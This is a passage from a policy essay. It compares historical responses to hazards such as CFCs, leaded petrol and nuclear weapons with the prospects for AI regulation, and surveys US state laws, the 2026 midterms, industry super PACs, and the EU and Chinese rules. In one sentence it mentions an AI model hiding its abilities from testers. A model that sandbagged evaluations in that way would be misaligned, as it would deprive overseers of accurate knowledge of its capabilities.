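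The 1987 treaty only halved CFC use, which was not enough, but governments kept tightening it. In ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), scientists estimate that the 2026 hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had stayed at their 2000 level. They expect the hole to recover by the 2070s, about a century after the warning. Farman, who led the team that found the hole, wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that the world might be escaping harm "by good fortune rather than good judgement". But when ministers accepted in 1989 that production of the chemicals had to end, he took it as a sign that they had at last recognised how serious the problem was.

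### Three long delays

The chemist Thomas Midgley discovered that adding lead to petrol stopped car engines from knocking. In 1922 another chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect in busy streets. In 1924 about a dozen workers making the additive died and others hallucinated insects, as Needleman and Gee describe in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Newspapers printed pictures of men in straitjackets, and New York banned leaded petrol.

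The leaded petrol industry still won. The US Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925 and planned to spend two or three days on alternatives. The conference ended in under seven hours without discussing them, although Midgley himself had driven to an engineers' meeting in 1921 in a car running on a blend of petrol and alcohol. Company representatives blamed the dead workers for carelessness and said nobody had shown any risk to the public. An expert committee then had seven months to examine 252 people. It found no good grounds for a ban but urged the government to fund long-term research.

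The government never did, and for the next 40 years the companies that sold lead paid for all the research on it. A Yale physiologist, Yandell Henderson, had predicted at the conference that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives similar examples of tobacco and oil companies misrepresenting critical data while governments were deciding policy, though it doesn't suggest AI companies share their motives.

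Leaded petrol began to disappear because lead ruined the catalytic converters that American carmakers needed to meet a 1970 clean air law, as Down To Earth's *World freed from toxic leaded petrol* explains. The harm to children had little to do with it. Public pressure mattered more in Britain, where ministers accepted a phase-out in 1983 after a year of vigorous campaigning. The Oxford Lead Symposium notes that filling stations there still sold leaded petrol until 2000. Asbestos took longer still. A British factory inspector described the harm from its dust in 1898, but Britain did not decide to ban the last common type until 1998.

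Climate change is the usual contrast with CFCs. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously, but voted 95–0 in 1997 to oppose the kind of treaty that governments agreed to in Kyoto that December. Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes the difference to what Americans thought they would gain and lose. Official estimates put the benefits of the ozone treaty at over a hundred times its cost, whereas Kyoto looked expensive and would have left most of the harm. Magraw (2008) replies that this comparison gives too little weight to how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. The two explanations are compatible, since the number of activities is a large part of why cutting emissions costs so much.

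The public has pushed governments in both directions on climate. Protests in France forced the government to drop a fuel tax rise in 2018, while millions joined school strikes for climate action the next year. According to the European Environment Agency, prevention is difficult because its costs come early and clearly fall on someone, while the costs of doing nothing come later and are harder to assign. Technology has made prevention somewhat easier. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s, partly because governments had subsidised them when they were expensive.

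Preparation for Covid-19 failed in a different way, because governments agreed on rules quickly but the rules achieved too little. The respiratory disease SARS killed nearly 800 people in 2003. Two years later, governments agreed on binding rules requiring every country to be able to detect and report outbreaks, but most missed the 2012 deadline. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an expert ranking, rated the United States the best-prepared country in the world, yet more than a million Americans went on to die of Covid-19.

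Voters gave politicians little reason to prepare. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after natural disasters but not for spending on preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. South Korea prepared after an outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, killed 38 people there in 2015 and caused public anger. The government changed the law to allow emergency approval of tests, and it approved its first Covid test in early February 2020, while American laboratories were still struggling with a faulty one.

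### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

The world's record with nuclear weapons is impressive compared with what informed people expected. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever built or acquired them, including South Africa, which gave them up. No country has used one in war since 1945.

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body should control all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from this history. According to one of them, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The non-proliferation treaty, in that work's account, became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted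 to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. A rival that is behind in AI might likewise see a proposed pause as an attempt to keep it behind.

The public did more to bring about the nuclear test ban. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test landed on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died that September. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against the bomb. Scientists later found radioactive strontium in American children's teeth, and in 1961 about 50,000 American women demonstrated against testing. In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground.

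The treaty removed most of the fallout that had frightened people, but the arms race continued, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons. Institutions had limited how many countries had the bomb, but they had not made those countries safe. On at least two occasions, a great deal may have depended on a single Soviet officer. During the Cuban missile crisis, by most accounts, Vasili Arkhipov refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo from his submarine. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm.

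Governments responded early to the dangers of nuclear power because they invented the technology and controlled it from the start. The United States had a committee on reactor safety by 1947 and required licences for private reactors from 1954, three years before its first commercial plant opened. The public became a major influence later, especially after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* includes nuclear power among technologies that existing institutions have long held back. Fear was only part of the reason, since American utilities had already cancelled many reactors because of rising costs.

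Restricting nuclear power probably led to more deaths. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany decided to close all its reactors and at first replaced much of their output by burning more coal. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. Coal was a convenient substitute, but much more dangerous than nuclear power. A quick public response is therefore not always a good sign, since people who can be too slow to fear lead can also be too quick to fear something safer.

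### What went with a fast response

People who study these cases often point to the same few features, which the table below compares across six of the cases and AI.

| Case | Visible victims | Cheap substitute | Few producers | Scientific agreement | Little military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Not needed for a short pause | Few laboratories | Yes, on the pause | Mostly |
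| CFCs | No | Yes, for many uses | Yes | Growing | Yes |
| Leaded petrol | Workers only | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Climate change | Hard to trace | Not until recently | No | Yes | No, since armies run on oil |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI | For some harms | For some uses | Yes, for now | No | No |

None of these features guarantees a fast response. With leaded petrol, workers' deaths made headlines, one company controlled the additive, and two dozen other industrial countries were already using a substitute, but the response still took half a century. Independent science was most clearly missing, which suggests that control of the evidence matters at least as much as visible victims.

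Scientists do not always have to agree before authorities act, either. A precaution needs much less proof if it causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. In 1854 the physician John Snow concluded that a London water pump was spreading cholera. Most experts rejected his theory, but the authorities removed the pump's handle the day after he recommended it. If he had been wrong, they could have put the handle back after inconveniencing some residents.

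Countries have tried to control weapons for centuries. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) concludes that a weapon's military value matters most to whether a ban succeeds, and that most of the successful bans cover weapons that were not very effective. Countries have respected a ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, but attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities collapsed. The paper also finds that agreements work better when the rule is simple and only a few countries need to accept it.

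These features are only a rough guide to what will happen with AI, because almost any theory could be made to fit so few cases.

### How AI scores

Some of AI's harms have visible victims. Prabhakar and Ramzanali list suicides that chatbots encouraged, faked sexual images and new kinds of fraud. Grieving parents can testify to a legislature, as the families of injured patients did. But a model that hides its abilities from testers creates no visible victims, and neither does a slow loss of political power. Going by the past, rules on children's use of chatbots will probably come well before rules on deception by AI models.

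Even a visible disaster might not slow a race between countries. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two competitors who would suffer equally from an AI disaster whoever was ahead. The prospect of disaster therefore doesn't affect their choice between leading and following, and a warning changes little unless it also leads to penalties. This assumes that a competitor can't protect itself by holding back. If waiting makes the disaster less likely, fear of it is a reason to wait. The Cuban missile crisis gives some support to both views, since it helped bring about a treaty but the arms race continued.

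AI has few good substitutes. A hospital can buy a specialised tool to read scans, but nothing else offers what the companies are aiming for, a single system that can do most mental work. A more realistic hope is a safer version of the same product, as unleaded petrol was. If safety adds little to the cost of AI, companies could switch as easily as shoppers gave up aerosols. If safety requires years of delay, the problem will be more like climate change. Governments could help by paying for safety research, as they did for solar panels.

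The small number of producers is the feature of AI that most favors regulation. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, so a government has few firms to inspect, and one company's change of mind could matter as much as DuPont's did. Some of these companies may even want rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that aviation leaders championed the first US air safety law, in 1926, because they thought flying could not reach its commercial potential without it. But rivals can block such requests. In the nineteenth century the owner of the Wedgwood pottery asked the British government to regulate conditions in all potteries, so that less careful competitors could not undercut him. Other manufacturers objected, and controls on lead took some 30 years.

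Governments also find physical things easier to control than information. Nuclear inspectors can track uranium, but the United States spent years trying to keep strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them, from spreading abroad. According to Vermeer, determined users got it anyway, American software companies probably lost sales, and the deliberately weakened versions left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023. AI's chips and data centres are large and countable, like nuclear plants, but a finished model is a file that anyone with a copy can pass on. Controls are therefore much more likely to work before a company releases a model than afterwards.

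AI scores poorly on scientific agreement because researchers still publicly dispute how dangerous it is. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that nuclear planners could describe a catastrophe in realistic detail, while scenarios for AI were vaguer. Companies hold much of the evidence, as they did with lead. But AI compares favorably with lead in one way, because many employees of AI companies have publicly asked for preparations to slow down, whereas the lead industry insisted that its product was safe.

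Of the factors that affect whether a dangerous technology can be restrained, military value is the least favorable for AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and finds the incentives to build AI far stronger. Chemical and biological weapons were unreliable in battle, and nuclear weapons brought no economic benefit. AI could give a government advantages in both war and business, so one that holds back expects to lose both.

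Overall, AI most resembles nuclear weapons, but it also has much of the economic appeal of fossil fuels. If the comparison holds, the most likely response is something like the test ban, which removed the harm voters could see but let the arms race continue. Even that took nine years, which is a very long time given how fast AI improves.

### What the record leaves out

The famous cases are a biased sample. All fourteen in *Late lessons from early warnings* are hazards that governments had once wrongly treated as harmless. Its editors also looked for false alarms, where officials had acted against a danger that turned out not to exist, and invited industry representatives to suggest some. They heard of a book with about 25 candidates and offered to include the strongest half-dozen. By their account, the people who had recommended the examples did not accept the offer because the examples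 proved too weak on closer examination. Some chapter authors had spent their careers fighting the hazards they described.

A collection of ignored warnings cannot show how often governments ignore warnings. Measuring that would require listing every credible warning from a particular period, including those that officials acted on and those that proved unfounded, and tracing what happened after each one. Optimists also choose their cases, and they often cite the Montreal Protocol partly because few other environmental treaties have worked as well.

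In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people are too pessimistic about restraint because technologies that nobody built are easy to miss. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint.

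Some of that restraint required little sacrifice. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive and risky, and missiles could do the same job. The heavy batteries of the time seem enough to explain the decline of early electric cars, though Maas attributes it partly to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine. He acknowledges that motives are often hard to establish, and that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in earlier cases. For instance, AI earns money at every stage of development, and no single institution owns it. He also thought public aversion to AI was weak, but that has changed in the United States, where about half of adults are now more concerned than excited about it.

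The most serious gap in the historical record is that it cannot include disasters that leave nobody to study them. If the chance of a nuclear war that killed everyone had been 2 per cent a year since 1945, the chance of surviving 80 years would have been about 20 per cent (0.98^80). At 1 per cent a year, it would have been about 45 per cent. If 100 planets had each run the 2 per cent risk for 80 years, about 20 would be expected to survive. Historians on all of those planets would find no such war in their records, and some would credit their institutions for avoiding one.

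A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so the long peace is some evidence that deterrence and treaties have helped. If a superintelligence could kill everyone, the absence of such a catastrophe would be much weaker evidence that safeguards had worked, because no one would survive to observe a failure. Near misses are more informative because people live to investigate them, but the nuclear ones came to light slowly. Arkhipov's part in the Cuban missile crisis did not become widely known until 2002, forty years after governments could have learned from it.

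## Whether public concern about AI becomes law

Public anger helped pass the American drug law of 1962 and remove lead from British petrol. In both cases politicians had to decide that disappointing voters was riskier than upsetting an industry. Most Americans now want stricter rules on AI, so it matters how often politicians give voters what they ask for.

### How closely policy follows opinion

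The best-known study of this question is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a change in national policy. For each question, they estimated what people in the middle of the income range and people richer than 90 per cent of the population wanted. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side and checked whether the change happened within four years.

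Gilens and Page found that the wishes of middle-income Americans, considered alone, predicted policy fairly well. Once they controlled for what the rich and interest groups wanted, the apparent influence of middle-income people almost disappeared, while the rich and interest groups kept most of theirs. They also found that the American system resists change of any kind. Even when 80 per cent of the public wanted a policy change, it was adopted only about 43 per cent of the time.

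Critics replied that rich and middle-income people mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to tell which group a government is responding to. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien re-examined the same questions in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that the two groups agreed on about 90 per cent of them. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and middle-income people 47 per cent. Omar Bashir (2015) found in simulations that the original method could miss the influence of ordinary people.

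The critics are probably right that the study exaggerated the gap between rich and middle-income Americans. But their reply is about income and mostly doesn't address the finding on interest groups, which matters for AI because the public's most likely opponent is an industry. The reply also doesn't change the 43 per cent figure. If that figure applied to AI, a safety law that four in five Americans supported would still be more likely to fail than to pass within four years. This is only a rough guide, since the data are more than two decades old and pollsters tend to ask about policies already in the news.

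Soroka and Wlezien are more encouraging in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), which covers the United States, Britain and Canada. They found that opinion and policy adjust to each other, much as a thermostat and a heater do. What a pollster picks up when asking whether people want "more" regulation is a difference:

demand for change = the policy people want − the policy they think they have

Suppose people want rules with a strictness of 60 on a scale of 100, and the present rules are at 20. The gap of 40 is the demand for stricter rules, and it puts pressure on politicians. If they raise the strictness to 45, demand falls to 15, even though people still want 60. Soroka and Wlezien found that governments tended to spend more on the things people wanted more of, and that demand for further increases then fell.

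AI differs from their cases in two ways. First, most of their evidence concerns spending, which governments have to revisit in each year's budget, while a legislature can leave an AI bill alone indefinitely. Second, public opinion works as a thermostat only if people can tell what the government's policies do. A voter who hears that the government has "acted on AI" may relax without knowing whether the new rule reduces the danger.

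Both reactions were also stronger on the issues the public cared about most. Political scientists call this kind of concern salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people when they vote, as distinct from what they say when a pollster asks about it.

### Washington's first attempts

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the largest AI models to tell the Commerce Department about very large training runs and share the results of their safety tests. Developers did not have to pass the tests or get permission before releasing a model. Because Biden had made the rule without Congress, Donald Trump could cancel it without Congress, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

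Congress could have passed something more durable. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, organised nine "AI Insight Forums", where senators met technology executives and other guests behind closed doors. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), who had objected to the secrecy at the time, recall that the resulting report emphasised new funding for AI and contained little on safeguards. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk systems and personal data then failed despite bipartisan support.

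Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think the closed doors also contributed to the failure, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals well enough to push for them. This is plausible but hard to test, since Congress also fails to pass many bills it has debated publicly.

By 2025 the argument had moved to whether the states could act instead. Republicans in Congress added a 10-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn announced a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor, but according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, she abandoned it in less than 24 hours. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026).

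The idea came back within months. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, described a Republican party openly split that November. Trump was trying to stop states from regulating AI, while some of his best-known supporters defended the states. In December he signed an order that threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws his administration considered "onerous". An order like this can pressure a state, but it takes Congress or a court to cancel the state's laws.

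The 99–1 vote is some evidence that senators fear public opinion on AI, though governors and state attorneys general of both parties had also lobbied hard against the ban. The vote was an easy way to please voters, because the Senate only had to leave existing law in place.

### What the state laws and the Accord require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is weaker than the bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The earlier bill, also by state senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and keep the ability to shut their models down. SB 53 instead makes large developers write their own safety rules, publish them and follow them. The state attorney general can sue a company that breaks its rules.

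New York's RAISE Act was also weakened before it became law. The version the legislature passed in 2025 applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, it would have required them to publish safety protocols, report serious incidents, and ensure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion. Only the last of these duties would have limited which models a company could release. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the bill close to California's, and a headline in Transformer described these changes as gutting it. The final law kept the duties to publish and report but dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

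The federal government's main response in 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of promises that the heads of six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and relies mainly on measures such as internal and external auditors, and that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

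| Measure | What developers have to do | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023–25 | Report very large training runs and safety test results | The Commerce Department, until Trump revoked the order |
| California's SB 53 | Publish safety rules and follow them; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | The state attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
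| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | The state attorney general, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat offences |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Form safety teams and hire outside auditors | Nobody |

A developer that spends billions of dollars a year on computing power could treat a $1 million fine as a minor expense, though a public lawsuit would embarrass it more.

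The Accord has a different weakness, which is that companies hire their own auditors and can usually replace them. They will also have hired them a month before the minimum standards are due. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. An audit can still be valuable, particularly if the auditor publishes the results or reports to a government. The Accord may also get companies used to inspections that a later law could make compulsory. But its value depends on what companies choose to do once attention moves elsewhere.

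### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. They will have at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll cited by Hickok and Rotenberg, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

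Most of the other evidence suggests that AI was not decisive, despite that figure. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that AI came last among the issues in several of NBC's own exit polls, behind the cost of living and corruption. In a Gallup poll it came tenth out of eleven, ahead of only climate change. The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank that dislikes regulation, so it has a reason to play AI down, but writers who favour strong AI laws report much the same. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5 per cent of voters named AI or data centres when the New York Times and Siena asked them in October to name their most important issue in their own words. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, most chose the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue, according to Boston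 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

These results are compatible because the pollsters asked different questions. A voter asked only about AI can honestly call it a major factor and say the same of prices, health care and corruption. Only a question that makes voters choose among issues can show which matters most to them. If 0.5 per cent of all voters had switched parties over AI, the gap between the candidates would have moved by one percentage point, enough to change only the closest races.

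CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most people who identified as Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they predominantly voted for Republican candidates. Many Democrats may have named AI as a reason for a choice they had already made. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. That is the better reading of the evidence. The 56 per cent is best taken as a sign that AI has become an ordinary political issue, which voters add to their other complaints.

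Politicians act on what they believe decided an election, though, even if they are wrong. A senator who wrongly believes that a colleague lost his seat over AI has as much reason to vote for an AI bill as one who is right. Blair Levin, a former telecommunications official, said in October that if Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate seat and Governor Greg Abbott lost in Texas, "everybody else in the political business" would conclude that the revolt against AI was real. Both happened. Brown and Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's opponent, had made data centres central to their campaigns, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes several other Democrats who won with the same approach.

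Voters turned one kind of concern, about data centres, directly into law. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that they voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, though other counts differ slightly. The Cato Institute notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. Hashim reports Goldman Sachs's warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of planned growth in US data centre capacity.

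If so, people worried about noise, water and electricity bills may slow AI more than people worried about extinction have. But a zoning rule doesn't make a model safer, and developers can build elsewhere. After the election, Google announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

### Money on both sides

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the elections, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The biggest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The rival network around Public First Action wants stronger safeguards. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that this network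 had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Anthropic gave its money to a nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections, though such a gift can free other money for campaigning.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress, with two races still uncalled. Public First, by its own figures, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

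Those are success rates of 85 and 59 per cent, but they show very little about whether the money helped candidates win. In March Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* noted that Leading the Future had paid for advertisements for candidates who were going to win anyway, while Public First had put its money into close contests. According to Sledge's analysis, only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. A donor can always raise its success rate by backing safe candidates, who may still be grateful for the support once they are legislators.

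The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. In June he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher. Lasher led by 39.1 per cent to 35 per cent with 85 per cent of votes counted, according to HR NEWS (2026).

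It is unclear whether the industry's spending caused Bores to lose. Lasher had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf. Weigel had reported months earlier that Bores was far from the front of the field when Leading the Future chose him as its first target, and that the attack helped his campaign. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the district may have chosen one supporter of AI rules over another.

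Leading the Future did worse in the autumn. Super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. In Florida the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but supported state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose. Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI employees. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

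But an industry campaign like this can influence laws without changing election results. A state legislator who is thinking of writing the next RAISE Act now knows that somebody may spend $8 million against her, and she may soften the bill to avoid that. Exit polls would not detect this influence, which is one way regulatory capture can happen without bribery.

Some people fear the opposite, that the leading companies will write strict rules to suit themselves. McHugh, Sutton and colleagues report in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* that David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of this in 2025, was still worried about it after the midterms. HR NEWS likewise describes the contest as one part of the AI industry against another, each with commercial interests. The main duties in SB 53 and the final RAISE Act apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which includes Anthropic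 but not the start-ups. This counts against the usual version of the accusation, that strict rules burden smaller rivals.

The bigger problem may be that neither network will fund calls for a pause, since both promote AI and differ over how to regulate it. In some polls, almost half of Americans want to pause the most powerful systems, but they have no funder of comparable size. In the first week of December, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, with a budget in the low millions of dollars. Campaign money can therefore narrow the options politicians hear about, even when the donors disagree.

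### Sixty votes and a signature

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will be able to pass any bill they agree on in the House. In the Senate, a minority can filibuster a bill by keeping debate going indefinitely, and it takes 60 of the 100 senators to end the debate. Democrats will have 56, so most bills will need at least four Republican votes even if every Democrat supports them. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman reminded his opponents that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes".

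Trump can then veto the bill. Overriding him takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everybody votes. At least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to defy a president of their own party. Opponents can stop a bill at any one of these points, which helps explain why so few popular changes happened in Gilens and Page's data.

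The hardest disagreement is over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state ones. Levin expected Democrats to refuse any bill that broadly overrides state rules, and Trump to refuse any bill that doesn't. The disagreement affects the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the safety of the most capable models, which was written by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, and to require audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. A stronger bill is easier to pass in the House, but a filibuster in the Senate is more likely to block it.

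On the morning after the election, Hashim expected a law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models to pass in the first few months of 2027. He reasoned that frightened Republicans would break with Trump, and that Trump, who hates losing, might sign a bill he would once have refused. The National Law Review (2026) is more cautious. It predicts hearings first, says many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections, and gives the best odds to measures with support in both parties, such as children's online safety and controls on chip exports.

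The cautious forecast looks more likely. Hashim's forecast requires several Republicans and the president to change their minds within months about an issue that few of their voters put first. The Democrats also disagree among themselves about licences, liability and taxes. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the pressure to deliver results to divide them further. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying in November against a special committee on AI that would take over part of their work.

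Congress has ways around these obstacles. It can attach AI rules to a bill the president badly needs, such as the annual defence authorisation, and leaders of both parties in the House wanted to use this year's to restrict chip sales to China. Committees can also demand documents and make executives testify without the president's signature. Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier companies to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can ignore that request in December, but from January the committees can subpoena any that don't answer. Hearings won't make a model safer, but they could make public some of the evidence that companies now keep private.

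The states will probably move faster than the federal government. Democrats now hold 30 of the 50 governorships and took full control of six more state governments, and no president can veto state bills. If California, New York and a few others adopt the same rule, most large developers will have to follow it everywhere, because they can't easily train a separate model for each state. This gives the industry a reason to campaign for a federal override, and the next deal over preemption could limit the states' power to regulate.

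### Europe and China

The European Union passed its AI Act without a great public outcry. The European Commission, whose members are not directly elected, proposed it in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. Negotiators added rules for general-purpose models late in the process, and the act became law in 2024. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce any serious risks they find and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. For a large company, that would be hundreds or thousands of times the maximum fine in California.

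That is much stronger than anything in American law, but it took more than five years to get from proposal to possible fines. The act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as deciding whom to hire, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Companies had complained about the cost, and the technical standards they were supposed to follow weren't ready. The European Parliament and the member governments both backed a delay in 2026.

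The EU can pass a law before most voters have thought about the subject, which also means that few voters notice when officials postpone one. A company that wants a delay has staff in Brussels to ask for it, while most of the job applicants the rules would protect don't know the rules exist.

China's government can move faster still. In July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, its regulators issued rules that make companies assess the security of public chatbots and register them with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, can order a service to stop. ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. This is still only a plan, and the government put an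 AI law on its legislative programme for both 2023 and 2024 without passing it in either year.

Regulating AI quickly is useful only if the government fears the right thing. China's 2023 rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and their first purpose is to stop people from generating text that the Communist Party dislikes. If China's leaders come to fear losing control of AI, they could act without a filibuster or a court to stop them. But if they decide that beating the United States matters more, voters can't overrule them and no free press can report that inspectors are failing to enforce the rules. China's response is therefore a poor test of whether public concern becomes law, but it does show that rules made quickly don't necessarily reflect public values.

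### The weakest step

Making a rule, the fourth of the six steps from danger to safety, is the weakest step in the United States. Public concern has been widespread since at least 2023, and by 2026 company leaders, senators of both parties and most voters were asking for some kind of regulation. Congress still has not passed a law that sets safety requirements for frontier models. For each of the two strongest state proposals, a governor from the party that now promises tougher federal rules kept the main safety duty from becoming law.

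The main difference between Washington and Europe is how many people in Washington can block a law. The third step could be blamed instead, since politicians can survive ignoring a demand that voters rank tenth out of eleven, and that low ranking does make every obstacle harder to overcome. But the data centre votes suggest that public demand is strong enough when people can act on it directly, and Europe made its rules with less public pressure than Americans have already applied.

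Enforcement could easily become the next weak point. The United States has had binding limits on selling advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of smuggling, until lawyers for its supplier, Nvidia, contacted them. The department then handed the case to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies only in November 2026, after weeks of press coverage. If officials need press coverage to enforce a rule about physical chips, they will find it harder to enforce one about what a model does inside a company's own computers.

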